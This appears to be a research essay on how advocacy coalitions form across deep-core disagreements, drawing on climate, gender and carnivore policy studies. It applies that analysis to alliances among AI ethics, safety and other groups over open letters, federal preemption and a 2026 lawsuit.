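In *Advocacy Coalitions, Beliefs and Climate Change Policy in the United States*, Kukkonen and colleagues (2017) asked which kinds of belief divide organisations into coalitions. They took a random sample of 648 articles about climate change from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and *USA Today*. The articles contained 1,410 relevant statements by 332 organisations. They sorted the statements into 17 beliefs and used the six most common.

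Three of those six were general and concerned whether climate science is valid, whether protecting the environment matters more than protecting the economy, and whether government should regulate industry to reduce emissions. The other three were about policy instruments: stricter fuel-efficiency standards for cars, more renewable energy, and cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit.

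The researchers linked two organisations whenever both agreed or both disagreed with a belief, then used a computer program to look for clusters of closely linked organisations. They measured the clustering by its modularity, which is near zero when organisations have no more links within their clusters than chance would produce. Researchers usually take a value above 0.4 as a sign of real divisions.

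| Beliefs used to link the organisations | Modularity | Coalitions found |
|---|---|---|
| Climate science, environment against economy, regulation of industry | 0.474 | Three, centred on the economy, ecology and science |
| Cap and trade, fuel efficiency, renewable energy | 0.265 | None |

The economy coalition, which included the Republican Party, fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks, made 97% of the statements that denied the validity of climate science and 90% of those that opposed regulating industry. Yet across the whole debate, 80% of the organisations that discussed cap and trade supported it. Support was 73% for fuel-efficiency standards and 89% for renewable energy.

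Kukkonen and colleagues think cap and trade was popular because it gave environmentalists a limit on emissions and businesses a market instead of a carbon tax. Senator John McCain, a Republican, argued for it on the grounds of national security and the profit motive. Supporters could therefore back the same bill for different reasons without changing their general beliefs about markets and nature.

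The study relies on newspaper statements, which show what organisations said in public but not whether they worked together. It also covers only two unusually consensual years, chosen to see what opponents could agree on. In studies of German pensions and Swiss climate policy, by contrast, policy instruments did divide the coalitions.

The researchers also didn't test deep-core beliefs separately. A preference for regulating industrial emissions is a policy-core belief, but it is close to a general view of markets and government. Some conservative and Christian groups also saw climate policy as a threat to the family, religion, patriotism and individual freedom. Deep-core beliefs may therefore have done much to create the three coalitions, even though they didn't stop members of different coalitions from supporting the same policy instrument.

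### Which disagreements keep people apart?

Perhaps allies need to agree only on what their field is currently fighting over. Karimo and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Shared positions on divisive beliefs explain interorganizational collaboration*, which covers climate policy in 11 countries. They argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because researchers decided in advance which beliefs ought to matter. Karimo and colleagues instead looked for the beliefs that caused the most disagreement in each country, and argue that agreement on those is what matters for collaboration.

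The beliefs that matter in disputes over nuclear power can differ from place to place. People in one country may treat it as a technical way to cut emissions, open to discussion like any other policy instrument, while people in another may treat it as a test of someone's whole attitude to nature and risk. Views can also shift from one to the other within a country, as they have in parts of Europe where Green parties have softened their opposition.

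Political institutions matter too. *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* (Satoh, Gronow and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys of 551 organisations involved in climate policy in nine countries. Each respondent named their organisation's long-term partners and rated policy statements from 1 to 5. The researchers used the ten most divisive statements in each country to calculate how far partners' beliefs differed.

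Partners differed by 0.95 points on average. The figure was 1.15 in Finland, where governments are usually broad coalitions, and 0.78 in South Korea, where one party more often controls the government. The same pattern held across the nine countries, although Japan and India did not fit it well, and the result was weaker without Finland or South Korea. A group that needs many parties' consent to pass a law has more reason to work with people who disagree with it.

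The United States was not one of the nine countries. It has two main parties, which should make cooperation between opponents less common, but it also divides power between the federal government and the states. Findings about Swedish committees may therefore overstate how likely alliances between opponents are in Washington.

### Coalitions based on identity

Most research using the framework concerns people who compete over one policy field. Weible, Crawford and colleagues argue in *Deep Core Advocacy Coalitions* that some coalitions form at a higher level, around a deep-core identity. They discuss coalitions based on transgender identity, abortion, traditionalist identity and rural life. People who share a traditionalist identity, for example, might campaign together on schools, health care and sport. The deep core would be the reason members of such a coalition work together, not just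 an influence on their views about one field.

These cases show that deep-core coalitions are possible, but not how common they are. *The Role of Threat in the Emotional Discourse of Gender Policy Conflicts*, by Crawford, Fullerton and Weible, describes research on how such coalitions form and respond to threats as a new area of study.

A closer test comes from Arkansas, which in 2021 passed one of the first American bans on gender-affirming care (medical treatment to support a transgender person's gender identity) for people under 18. In *Examining emotional belief expressions of advocacy coalitions in Arkansas' gender identity politics*, Fullerton and Weible analysed what people told legislators about the bill. The speakers formed competing coalitions that differed in their emotions, deep-core beliefs and policy-core beliefs. But negative emotions and policy-core beliefs had the largest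 effects in explaining which coalition a speaker belonged to.

So even in a dispute about identity, deep-core beliefs were not the best predictor. One reason may be that policy-core beliefs are closer to the decision. Someone who thinks the treatment harms children will almost certainly support the ban, but a general belief about what makes someone male or female is less directly tied to it. If the general belief led to the narrower one, a statistical comparison could attribute most of the effect to the narrower belief and understate the deep core's importance.

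*Characterizing allies and opponents in gender policy debates* (Fullerton, Durnová and Weible, 2025) found that the Arkansas coalitions tended to attribute more negative emotions to their opponents. When they spoke about their allies, they used positive and negative emotions about equally often. This fits the devil shift, and it could make later agreement harder even on subjects where the two sides' interests overlap.

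Sometimes only one side treats a dispute as a matter of identity. In 2021 Colorado's governor proclaimed a "MeatOut" day, encouraging people to go without meat. Participation was voluntary, but the proclamation angered many people in ranching areas. Gabehart (2025), in *Understanding coalitions' emotion-belief expressions and rural identity*, found that rural opponents spoke with negative emotion about deep-core beliefs rooted in rural life, while urban participants mainly expressed policy-core beliefs and positive emotions. Even a sensible compromise on diet or emissions might therefore not have addressed the ranchers' anger.

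### Beliefs, identity and the devil shift

People often identify with those who agree with them, so identity and belief are hard to separate. In *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents in Swedish carnivore management*, Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt (2020) tried to compare how each affects people's views of their opponents. Since 2009, Sweden has had regional committees in which hunters, conservationists, farmers, politicians and others make some decisions about carnivores together. The researchers surveyed about 305 committee members in 2013 and again in 2017, with response rates of 62% and 71%.

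They first sorted members into a hunting side and a conservation side, each made up of that interest's representatives and the members who shared their views and worked with them. They then regrouped members by the side they identified with instead of the side whose views they shared. Members also named the interest or interests they thought had the most power over carnivore policy. In the 2013 answers from southern Sweden, with members grouped by belief, the two sides saw the same committees differently.

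| Named as most powerful | By the hunting coalition (34 people) | By the conservation coalition (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 20.6% | 100% |
| Conservationists | 73.5% | 25% |

Each side tended to think the other was winning. The researchers take this as evidence of a devil shift, although they had no independent measure of power and so could not tell which side was more mistaken. They also did not measure whether members thought their opponents were malicious.

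Nilsson and colleagues conclude that shared beliefs produce a stronger devil shift than shared identity does, because the belief-based coalitions had the larger statistical difference in 7 of 12 comparisons. But if there were no real difference and each comparison were a coin toss, beliefs would still have the larger difference in at least 7 of the 12 about 39% of the time. The two ways of grouping people also gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.77. A safer conclusion is that both beliefs and identity are associated with a distorted view of opponents.

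The devil shift did not shrink significantly over four more years of committee work, from 2013 to 2017. Conditions for building trust were better than in most political fights, because the members had legal authority to make decisions together and the country had a long tradition of consultation. Regular meetings may help people reach decisions without changing what they think of each other.

### Feminists and traditionalists against transgender rights

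Some feminists and religious conservatives have campaigned together against transgender rights, although they want opposite things for women. The feminists believe that men have long exploited women's ability to bear children and that society imposes femininity on girls. They want access to abortion, equal rights for gay people and an end to traditional gender roles. The conservatives generally believe that God or nature gave women a special role as mothers. Many want to restrict abortion, same-sex marriage and divorce. The philosopher Judith Butler wrote in 2021 that it made no sense for these feminists to join such an alliance.

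It makes more sense as an alliance for one purpose. Both movements want laws to define women by sex at birth, not gender identity. A law can do that without settling whether women should have abortions or stay at home with their children, so neither side has to give up its wider aims to support it.

Shared language helps them manage their remaining disagreements. Both warn that transgender rights will "erase" women, and both object to stereotypes, but they mean different things. The feminists mean that nobody should expect a girl to be feminine, while the conservatives mean that clothes and mannerisms are superficial and that the important difference between the sexes is that women give birth. Each movement can repeat the same slogan to its own supporters with its own meaning. The political scientist Maarten Hajer described this process in 1993, arguing that a common story can unite people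 with incompatible commitments by hiding what they disagree about.

The two movements also share a very general belief that sex is a basic fact which the law ought to recognise, but they disagree about whether that fact gives women a particular role in life. People can thus share some deep-core beliefs while disagreeing on others. This alliance works because the bills it supports depend on the shared belief. A bill on abortion would depend on the disputed one, and would put most of the partners on opposite sides.

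This case is a strong counterexample to the claim that deep-core conflict prevents alliances. It is weaker evidence about how well the partners work together, because their published statements show what they have in common but little about their private arguments or the people who left because they could not accept the other side.

### How long do coalitions of convenience last?

Satoh and colleagues write that coalitions of convenience are "likely to be short-lived". This is reasonable, but they mention it in passing and did not measure it. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates* notes little systematic evidence on how even ordinary coalitions form and persist. Nobody seems to have followed a large sample of coalitions of convenience from beginning to end, so any estimate of their typical lifespan would be a guess.

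The evidence from individual cases is mixed. In January 2007, ten American companies from the electricity industry, including coal-mining companies, joined leading environmental groups to ask for federal limits on emissions. They wanted cuts of 10% to 30% over 15 years, and some of the executives argued for them before a Senate subcommittee. Other environmentalists were suspicious, partly because one of the companies, Duke Energy, was seeking permits for new coal plants. A cap-and-trade bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate.

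Support for cap and trade then fell, ending a wider agreement that had lasted only a few years. Kukkonen and colleagues link the fall to a revived campaign against climate laws, which spread opposition to regulation in general. This suggests that deep-core beliefs about government can undermine an agreement that once avoided them. The recession that began in late 2007 is another possible cause, since it made policies that might raise energy prices harder to defend.

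The feminist and traditionalist campaigns have lasted longer. Groups in both movements published their shared arguments from 2015 to 2023, although particular partnerships may have been much shorter. Their common cause has stayed narrow, and they have had the same opponents throughout.

An alliance can be short-lived and still succeed, because partners who wanted only one law have no reason to stay together after it passes. The alliances that researchers study are probably also unrepresentative. Researchers are unlikely to notice one that collapsed after two meetings, and partners who cooperate for 20 years may come to share beliefs and no longer look like a coalition of convenience.

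Self-interest can also help hold an alliance together. Policy & Politics' *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (2026) summarises a study by Pechmann and Hinkel, who treat people's views about their own interests as "material beliefs" alongside their beliefs about the good of society. They argue that opponents can also come together without negotiating, as old coalitions dissolve, newcomers arrive, or different groups' beliefs gradually converge. The original alliance of opponents may then disappear while the cooperation continues.

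### When deep-core differences matter

Deep-core differences are most likely to prevent an alliance when the potential partners are on opposite sides of a dispute about identity. A government can compromise much more easily on how many wolves to allow than on whether the law should recognise someone as a woman. The conceptual article *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* argues that the framework has no separate account of how emotion works, and that this omission may matter most in moral disputes about identity. But it points out that policymakers sometimes promote a coalition's aims without any emotional attachment to the coalition. Such people may be able to work with partners whom the coalition's most committed members would reject.

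Political identity can prevent an alliance before anyone discusses its aims. A report from the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) cites research by Henry and colleagues, who found that people formed like-minded networks mainly because they avoided ideological opponents, and less because they were drawn to people who agreed with them. The report also cites work by Kegler and colleagues on politically divided communities, where only one political side took part in some local coalitions, especially at first. Some groups stayed away because they believed in privacy, independence or individualism, even though they might have agreed with a coalition's goals.

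Deep-core beliefs may also matter more while a field is young. *A Three‐Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Garic, 2025) cites earlier work by Ingold and colleagues, who argued that shared deep-core beliefs, past collaboration, and signals from scientists and other influential people help give a new field its lasting structure. That seems to conflict with the expectation that people in young fields will work with almost anyone. But both could be true if people cooperate freely at first and then, as the field settles, return to those they already trust from other disputes. In that case, an early alliance between opponents would be poor evidence of a lasting one, including in AI policy.

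Time strains an alliance more when the partners have different deep-core beliefs, because each new decision gives them another chance to disagree. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such partners agree on 80% of the decisions in their field, while partners with similar beliefs agree on 95%. The chance of agreeing on ten decisions in a row would be about 11% for the partners with different beliefs and 60% for those with similar ones. Real allies can survive some disagreements, but a difference that barely affects one campaign could still break up an alliance over a decade.

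A wider agenda has the same effect much faster. The power companies and environmental groups could support a limit on emissions together, but probably not a new coal plant. Partners can protect an alliance by keeping its purpose narrow and agreeing either to stay silent or to oppose each other openly on everything else. This becomes difficult when legislators combine several subjects in one bill, because each partner must then decide how much to concede on the subjects that divide them to get what they both want.

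## What has held or strained alliances between the AI camps?

Since 2023, people from different AI camps have signed the same letters, fought the same bills and gone to court over the same dangers. These alliances have had mixed results, but deep-core differences have seldom been the main reason. The hardest fights have been over federal preemption, because a bill can give one partner what it wants by taking away something another already has.

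### The pause letter and the "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree. Bengio, Soares and Elon Musk signed it, and so did the economist Daron Acemoglu and Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

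The drafters included something for each camp. The letter's first reference is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others about the harms of large language models. The letter raises the risks of propaganda and lost jobs before the risk of machines that might outnumber and outsmart people. It also calls for watermarks on AI-made content, independent audits, liability for harm and dedicated regulators, all of which people could support without believing in superintelligence.

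Within days, Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major rejected the letter that had cited their work. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation and associated it with a future in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans", colonise space and create trillions of digital people.

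The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* held the people and companies that deploy AI responsible for its harms, and urged regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploited workers. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought the priorities in the Future of Life Institute's open letter benefited that institute's supporters. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that the Musk Foundation was one of that institute's major donors.

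The sharpest division was therefore over whose welfare counts. Yet the letter contains no argument about distant generations, so the charge of longtermism was aimed more at the organisers than at its text. The objection was reasonable, because whoever runs a joint campaign decides what it asks for next and gets most of the press attention. Partners who distrust the organisers' wider aims have reason to stay away even when they like some of the demands.

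The division is probably not why the letter failed to bring about a pause. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) recalled that Silicon Valley ignored the letter, and The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* judged that it had no effect on the industry's pace. The letter asked competing companies to stop voluntarily, and four more signatures would not have changed their reasons for continuing. The quarrel did more damage to later cooperation, because it established the habit of describing the field as a war between "ethics" and "safety".

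### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021) had already suggested in *Bridging the Gap* how people worried about present harms could work with people worried about future ones. They borrowed a concept from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people adopt a rule together without settling the theory behind it. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries accepted without agreeing on where rights come from.

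Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when nobody is likely to settle the underlying disagreement soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They think rules against AI-made disinformation would suit both groups. Someone in the ethics camp might want to protect voters from manipulation now, while a longtermist might want a society that can still reason clearly when more dangerous systems arrive. Other candidates include limits on military AI, on which the two groups had already worked together, and greater caution about publishing research that criminals could misuse.

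They support their case with three historical examples. In 1975, biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California to agree on standards for experiments with recombinant DNA, which helped shape the public debate. Scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have lost influence as a result. Three cases they picked themselves are weak evidence, though, and the scientists in the two successes had more in common professionally than Gebru and Yudkowsky do.

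Stix and Maas also give three warnings. Partners who have not examined their disagreement can't tell when the agreement will break down. A quick deal may end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And careless partners may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which doesn't commit them to anything.

On paper, the pause letter was a good opportunity for an agreement of this kind, because both sides wanted watermarks and neither was going to convert the other. But its drafters included their theory of AI, writing about "powerful digital minds" and the loss of control over civilisation, so anyone who signed would have endorsed a picture of AI that the four authors considered false. A letter that asked only for watermarks, audits and liability might have won them over, but it would have left out the pause, which was the drafters' reason for writing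 a letter at all.

### The alliance against the moratorium

The proposed moratorium on state AI laws made it much easier for people to cooperate. When the Senate rejected it in July 2025, its opponents included safety advocates, child-safety groups, trade unions and right-wing populists. Leicht's *The Flood* describes an alliance of people who in 2016 might have been on the floor of the Democratic convention or on the editorial board of Breitbart, a right-wing news site.

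The groups that opposed the ten-year moratorium disagreed about almost everything else, including how far to trust markets and whether AI could cause extinction. These differences mattered little because the moratorium threatened every group. Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* explains that it would have blocked the laws each group most favoured and offered nothing in return.

Groups can defend the existing situation together for entirely different reasons, but to replace it they have to agree on a replacement. Suppose a union wants limits on software that monitors workers, a parents' group wants rules for companion chatbots, and a safety group wants tests for dangerous models. All three will fight a moratorium on state AI laws, because each loses if states can't pass them. But the union and the parents' group have little reason to spend time or money on a federal bill that requires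 only the tests.

The 99 to 1 vote is a poor measure of the alliance's strength. The margin suggests that many senators abandoned the moratorium once it was clearly going to lose, and the tally does not show which of its opponents persuaded them. The alliance survived a second attempt at a moratorium in Congress that autumn but had less success with the president. In late November, the National Education Policy Center noted that a draft executive order on the subject had leaked and that the White House had paused it. Trump signed an order in December, and because he did not need the Senate's votes, the alliance could not stop him in the same way.

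### One word, many aims

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that more than 50,000 people had signed and described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

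*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists many of them, including Bengio, Hinton, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. None of the four people who wrote the 2023 reply is on Hardin's list.

The two conditions helped unite people who disagree about who should decide. Someone who trusts scientists could support the first, and someone who trusts the public could support the second. Because both had to be met, nobody had to say which mattered more. Their disagreement would surface only if one condition were met without the other, for example if scientists declared a design safe but voters still opposed it.

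The signatories also had different reasons for signing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wrote that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children, turns people into "slop junkies" and earns fortunes from advertising. He said this was what the big companies meant by "superintelligence".

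*Conflationary Alliances*, the introduction to a series of posts on LessWrong, describes the danger of building an alliance around a vague word. People often have different ideas of justice but team up to fight for it because they agree that something called justice is good. If they ask exactly what each of them means, they may find that they want different things, so members who value the alliance have a reason to keep the word vague. The essay suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may work in the same way. Its author is willing to join such an alliance if its members openly admit that they mean different things.

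This objection overlaps with Stix and Maas's case, but it concerns a different kind of disagreement. Stix and Maas want partners to support the same policy for different reasons, while the LessWrong essay is about partners who use the same word for different policies. A simple way to tell these apart is to ask whether the same result would satisfy all the partners.

By that test, the superintelligence statement does fairly well in principle. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and Russell and Moore could both be satisfied if nobody built it, although Moore might keep objecting to it for longer than Russell. Gordon-Levitt's complaint is different, because companies could give up superintelligence and still sell addictive chatbots, which would leave his main worries untouched. A strict law on chatbots would please him but do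 little to address Bengio's concerns.

The organisers also exaggerated how much agreement they had found. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, turned this into the claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But someone can want regulation without opposing superintelligence, and the 95% presumably includes people who had no opinion.

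The Future of Life Institute's next project, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), dealt with the problem of different aims by including more of them. People from several movements wrote it in a series of workshops and approved it in New Orleans in January. One of its 33 principles repeats the demand on superintelligence, while others concern child protection, monopolies, privacy, religious freedom and criminal penalties for executives. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) names supporters as different as Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes their common complaint as Silicon Valley's reckless deployment of AI.

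Meredith Whittaker, one of the ethics camp's best-known figures, also endorsed the declaration. It was easier for someone with her views to accept than the 2023 letter had been, because its preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Gebru and her colleagues had accused the institute itself of wanting something close to that. The institute had now publicly rejected the posthuman future they objected to, whether or not its beliefs had changed.

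Some of the principles are specific enough for a legislator to use, such as the one that would make companies test chatbots before release to find out whether they increase suicidal thoughts. Others are as vague as Stix and Maas feared. For example, a trade union and a conservative family group can both support "shared prosperity" and still disagree about taxes, wages and welfare. The signatories endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles, so nobody has promised to campaign for all 33.

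Drafting a text face to face is a stronger form of coordination than signing a letter, but the alliance still depends heavily on one organisation. The Future of Life Institute organised both appeals and has begun an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. It is unclear who would keep Bannon and the teachers' union working together if the institute lost interest or funding.

### Leicht's deal between safety advocates and accelerationists

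In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht argues that safety advocates have overlooked accelerationists, who would make better partners than their current allies. He says both groups believe AI will transform the world and want to see its potential realised, while many of the safety advocates' current allies doubt that transformation or would rather prevent it.

He also thinks both groups are running out of time. Voters care most about jobs and children, so politicians will write laws about those subjects, and people focused on advanced AI will lose influence on both sides. Safety advocates could try to add a clause on dangerous models to a popular child-safety bill. But Leicht doubts that child-safety groups would risk their own bill to save the clause if industry lobbyists demanded its removal in the last week of negotiations.

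Leicht proposes a trade in which safety advocates would get strong federal rules for the most advanced models, with at least light testing before release or basic obligations for the largest developers. In return, Congress would override some state AI laws, including some unrelated to catastrophic risk. Dean Ball, another policy writer, had proposed a similar deal in which Congress would adopt California's transparency law for advanced AI. Leicht thought this offered safety groups too little, because they would risk their other alliances to protect a law that was not in much danger.

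The two groups would have to negotiate privately at first. Leicht expects that if the talks failed, safety groups would hurt their standing with their allies just by having taken part. He suggests that the organisations most tied to those allies could publicly express mild reservations about the deal while privately telling congressional offices that they would not fight it.

This is a frank account of how legislation often passes, but it also shows why the allies would object to the proposal. The deal would require safety advocates not to add rules on present harms, while Congress might cancel state laws on those same harms. Workers and parents could lose protections in a negotiation they had not joined. A union that found out afterwards would have good reason not to trust a safety group again.

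One of Leicht's reasons for hurrying has also become weaker. He expected Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, to frighten congressional offices away from safety groups. The fund started with $100 million, but by spring 2026 Leicht was reporting that its attacks had raised the profile of its first target, Alex Bores, and brought him donations.

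### Why safety groups rejected the Great American AI Act

In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which came close to the trade Leicht wanted. According to *The Flood*, it would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, made them easier to enforce, and given the government's AI testing centre more money and authority. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

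Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. They considered preemption unacceptable and called the draft industry capture, meaning that the companies had gained control of the rules meant to restrain them. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads against Trahan. Leicht writes that the ads left out the draft's safety measures and linked preemption to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

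Leicht attributes the rejection to two tactical choices. The groups believed that public concern about AI was growing, so they expected a better deal later. They had also committed to the alliance that defeated the moratorium, and most of its members would never give up state laws in return for rules on catastrophic risk. Leicht liked the draft and admits to some bias. He also concedes that the state laws are strong, so a safety group could have opposed the exchange on its merits.

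Loyalty and timing explain the decision better than any of the four commitments. Safety groups and the draft's supporters both wanted federal rules for advanced AI, and a disagreement about technology or future generations would not have led them to fight over preemption. But the alliance that had protected state laws in 2025 made it harder to trade those laws away a year later.

So far, the safety groups' decision to hold out for a better compromise looks wiser than Leicht feared. Leicht had worried that the attacks would scare politicians away from new ideas, but Trahan kept working on the subject and dropped the part that the groups hated most. By December 2026 Trahan was sponsoring one of the three regulator bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. This is only one case, and no bill has become law, so the groups may still have turned down a real compromise for a better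 one that never passes.

Party politics may explain more of this than the advertisements do. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so Trahan had less need for Republican partners who wanted preemption. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, studied how party divisions enter AI policy by surveying 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and following AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Support came from both parties, partly because AI was so new that neither had settled on a position.

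The researchers also describe "subsystem shopping", in which people attach a new issue to whichever policy field will cause the least trouble. A bill on AI in insurance, for example, might avoid the party fights that a bill on AI in policing would start. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to already partisan subjects, as lobbyists organised, and as legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Only about 2% of invited legislators answered the survey, and the bills studied had all become law, so the study may make the early period look more harmonious than it was. But it offers a plausible reason why left and right could defend state laws together and may still struggle to agree on a federal one.

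Campaign spending has also made such agreements harder. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat Bores, who was responsible for New York's AI safety law. Public First, a network of political funds connected to Americans for Responsible Innovation, spent heavily to support him. Leicht puts the total spending on his behalf at $19 million. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Leicht reports that congressional leaders have since encouraged members not to take a position on AI, because support from one side attracts attacks from the other. This gives politicians who might have brokered a deal between the two camps a good reason to avoid both.

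### Extinction warnings in a consumer lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes them as a coalition of online-safety and consumer groups, yet their complaint refers to products "that could kill us all".

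According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which consumer groups more often use against practices such as misleading advertising. They list five practices they consider unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves. As evidence, they quote the companies' executives on the danger of catastrophe. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case the next day, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

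Public Citizen does not trust those executives. Its *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accused AI companies of warning about cyberattacks while fighting to weaken or block safeguards. But Public Citizen can still use the executives' warnings in court without believing they are sincere. If they are sincere, the companies are knowingly taking an enormous risk with other people's lives, and if not, the executives have misled the public about their products. Either would embarrass a company accused of unfair business practices, though a judge may find that neither breaks the law.

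In this case, groups that campaign on present harms are also using talk of extinction to strengthen their own argument, which reverses the usual complaint that such talk is a distraction. The case comes closer than the open letters to what Stix and Maas had in mind. The plaintiffs are asking for one specific court order and need to agree on a legal theory, but not on how much future generations matter or how likely extinction is. They also cite recent events, such as cyberattacks by AI systems, alongside distant dangers, so a judge who finds superintelligence far-fetched still has something to consider.

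A freeze could divide the catastrophic-risk camp, since its members already disagree about whether Anthropic should exist. A settlement offer might also divide the plaintiffs. The companies could promise better protection for children and stricter controls on models that help hackers, in return for permission to keep developing more powerful models. A group that mainly wants to protect children might reasonably accept, but anyone who joined the case out of fear of extinction would gain almost nothing.
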